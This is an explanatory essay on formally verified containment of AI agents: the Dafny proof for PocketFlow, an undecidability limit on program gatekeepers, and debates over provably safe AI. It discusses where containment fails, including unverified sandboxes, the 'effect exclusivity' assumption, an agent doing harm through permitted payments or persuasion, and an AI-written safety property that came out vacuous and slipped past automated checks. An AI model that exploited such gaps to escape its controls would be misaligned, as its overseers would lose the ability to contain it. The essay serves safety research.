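AI agents usually act through a framework, ordinary software that passes the model's requests to files, websites and other programs. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) describe a proof about PocketFlow, a minimal framework they chose because it has the same basic loop as larger ones. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and believe it is the first such proof for an agent framework.

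In the proof, the AI is a procedure with no body that may return any action of the permitted types. The verifier has to consider every such action, so the proof assumes nothing about the model's training or goals. PocketFlow's interface has four types of action, and the policy allows the agent to read files only inside a chosen folder, use only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

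A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before a step, a is the action the AI requests, e is what the framework does in response and s′ is the state afterwards. If a is a request to read a file outside the folder, Π requires e to be an event with no outside effect. The proof uses refinement, as seL4's does. Moon and Varshney first show that an abstract model of the framework satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions. They then show that each step of a more detailed model matches an abstract step with the same action, and that if the abstract step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed one. So the detailed model never breaks the policy, no matter what chooses the actions.

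The proof about PocketFlow is a close counterpart to seL4's integrity theorem, but it is more brittle because it depends on more unverified software. Dafny translates the verified code into Python, so users have to trust Dafny's compiler, Python itself and the operating system underneath. They also have to trust that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, but they note that nobody has verified the usual sandboxes either, and mention a flaw in Linux that had existed for almost a decade.

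Moon and Varshney say that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every action a perfect strategist could request. But effect exclusivity is a claim about a particular installation, and if that claim is false, a more capable agent is more likely to find out.

AI also wrote most of the proof, with two Claude models producing the specifications, models and proofs for two example agents, one that reads files and one that searches documents. Each of four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and Dafny then checked each path through the program in under three seconds. In two of the runs, the AI had access to the framework's code while it wrote the safety property, and for the document-searching agent this produced a vacuous result. The template for the property had no field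 for what that agent does, so the AI left the nearest field empty. A condition on everything recorded in an empty field is always true. Three automatic tests, including one meant to catch vacuous specifications, missed the problem. Moon and Varshney found it themselves and say that another test is needed.

### Harm inside a permitted action

Moon and Varshney say their method covers only properties that people can express in terms of typed actions and their details, modelled events, and the system's state. It does not cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because those depend on what the AI's words mean.

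Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and its framework provably blocks any payment above £500. The agent could still make 100 payments of £500 to the wrong supplier. Engineers could have the framework record the running total and block anything beyond £2,000 a day, since that is a condition on the state, and restrict payments to suppliers on a list. But no condition of this kind establishes that a listed supplier delivered the goods, so the agent could approve a false invoice for £400 without breaking a rule. The proof guarantees that such losses stay within £2,000 a day, which may be enough for the company.

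An interface gives a strong guarantee when each permitted action can do only a little harm, whatever the agent intends by it. Some permitted actions can do much more. Moon and Varshney warn that if an interface lets the agent run any command on the computer, the guarantee covers little more than the fact that the agent ran a command. To a lesser degree, the same problem arises if the agent can send a person any text. A proof that the agent talks only to one government minister would not limit what it could persuade her to do.

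### Programs that no rulebook can clear

An agent that writes software is especially hard to restrict in this way, because a new program could do almost anything when it runs. A gatekeeper could try to judge each program from its code before letting it run. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no gatekeeper can do this perfectly.

The theorem concerns a gatekeeper with two fixed rulebooks, one of permitted programs and one of forbidden ones. Each entry needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. Three assumptions matter:

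- The programs can express any computation and may run for ever.
- The rule concerns what a program visibly does, not how its code looks.
- A procedure that always finishes has to be able to check each certificate.

Suppose a program must never delete a certain file. If a program breaks this rule, the gatekeeper can prove it by running the program until it deletes the file. But suppose a program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes the file if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists. That claim is Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, so nobody can currently certify the program.

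The general proof replaces Goldbach's conjecture with the question of whether some other computation ever stops. If every safe program had a certificate, a machine could settle any such question by running the computation and searching for a certificate at the same time, since one of the two would eventually succeed. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can settle all such questions, so some safe programs have no certificate. Pérez-Acle proves a stronger limit for two other rules, one requiring that a program's output not depend on a secret and the other that the program eventually answer every request. For each of these rules, no rulebook can certify all the programs that comply, and none can certify all those that don't.

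A gatekeeper can find out whether a program deletes the file within an hour by running it in a sandbox for an hour. But Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that always answers correctly must take almost as long as the time limit on some programs, so a faster one will sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

Declining to answer is safe, and so the theorem is much less of a threat to gatekeepers than its title suggests. Let P be all the permitted programs and O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to accept. It needs only a checkable set A such that

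O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

If a company needs 200 scripts for its monthly reports, and programmers can write them all without loops or commands that delete files, the gatekeeper can accept only scripts that contain neither. A program can check this by scanning the code. The gatekeeper will reject many harmless scripts, but none that the company needs. Omohundro's gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs, because it accepts only those that come with a valid proof. The Linux kernel similarly checks small extension programs and rejects any that it can't prove safe.

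The theorem therefore doesn't rule out guarantees for systems designed to be checkable, such as the seL4 kernel. It also doesn't apply to PocketFlow's verified layer, which checks each action when the agent requests it and doesn't have to predict what a program will do. The theorem does rule out a gatekeeper that accepts every safe program and no dangerous one.

Pérez-Acle also tested how often the difficulty arises. Among 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, about 1.6 percent took a forbidden action, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of them. He concludes that the difficulty is rare among ordinary programs but certain among programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper. His claim about ordinary programs is the weaker of the two, because random strings of instructions are not much like real software.

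### The cost of staying checkable

All these designs restrict what an AI system can do. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that explicit, verified software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so verification won't cover some risky uses. Omohundro wrote that an AI system unable to prove its plan safe has "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another critic replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would be cripplingly uncompetitive.

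How much a gatekeeper rule would limit a company's use of AI depends on which tasks the rule covers. Suppose AI could do 100 of the company's tasks, 30 of which have a specification worth checking. A rule that every task must pass a gatekeeper would prevent the company from using AI for the other 70. If only five tasks could cause a disaster, a rule for those five would block at most five. It would block fewer if most of the dangerous tasks have exact specifications, such as switching parts of a power grid on and off, and more if most are tasks such as negotiation, where much of the danger comes from what the AI says.

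Proving is becoming a smaller part of the work. Tegmark reports that when AI systems write code with a proof that it meets its specification, they now succeed 82 percent of the time in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. A failed attempt wastes only computing time, because the checker rejects it. These rates don't measure whether the specification was right, which people still have to decide.

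Security specialists see value in such proofs but rank other work higher. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts and leaders to rank areas of work by importance. Provable mechanisms against specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission, came ninth. Clear permissions for what agents may do came third, and someone must define those permissions before anyone can prove that a gatekeeper enforces them. The paper discloses that one of its lead authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

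Hatfield-Dodds also argues that keeping AI as a mere tool is unstable. Somebody can ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically and ask again, and the tool has become an agent. A gatekeeper attached to one company's model can't stop people doing this with other models. Omohundro proposes putting gatekeepers on the things that AI systems act through, as with the DNA synthesiser that makes only approved sequences. A check built into the machine applies to every AI system that uses it, including those whose owners accept no restrictions. This also weakens the objection about competition, because a rival with an unrestricted model faces the same check. But the check protects people only if nearly every such machine has it, because the customers it was meant to stop would seek out machines without it.

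*Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes a more ambitious gatekeeper, built by people and frontier AI systems together, that fully understands the real-world consequences of an agent's actions. Such a gatekeeper would need a model of the world, which a check on file names or payments does not. The programme aimed to finish with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain. When Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" in early 2025, a defender conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet and said that projects ARIA and others were funding would test it. Moon and Varshney's proof shows that the simpler kind of gatekeeper is possible for a small framework, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can build the kind ARIA described.

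Hatfield-Dodds has also bet against a physical demonstration, a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) lists such a lock among projects that would advance the approach. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail, and staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI. He wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a verified design, proved that it can't be picked mechanically, and made at least three working copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and lock-pickers must be able to study it in advance. If such a lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. He wins if one succeeds and loses if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, both sides give half their stakes to charity.

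Hatfield-Dodds's opponent later put his own chance of winning below 10 percent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede. At these odds, the bet is worth taking only if that chance is above about 9 percent. The discussion showed no result as of July 2026, and the first deadline is 31 December. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built a lock, that will be much stronger evidence about how much effort people have put into physical guarantees than about whether such a lock is possible.
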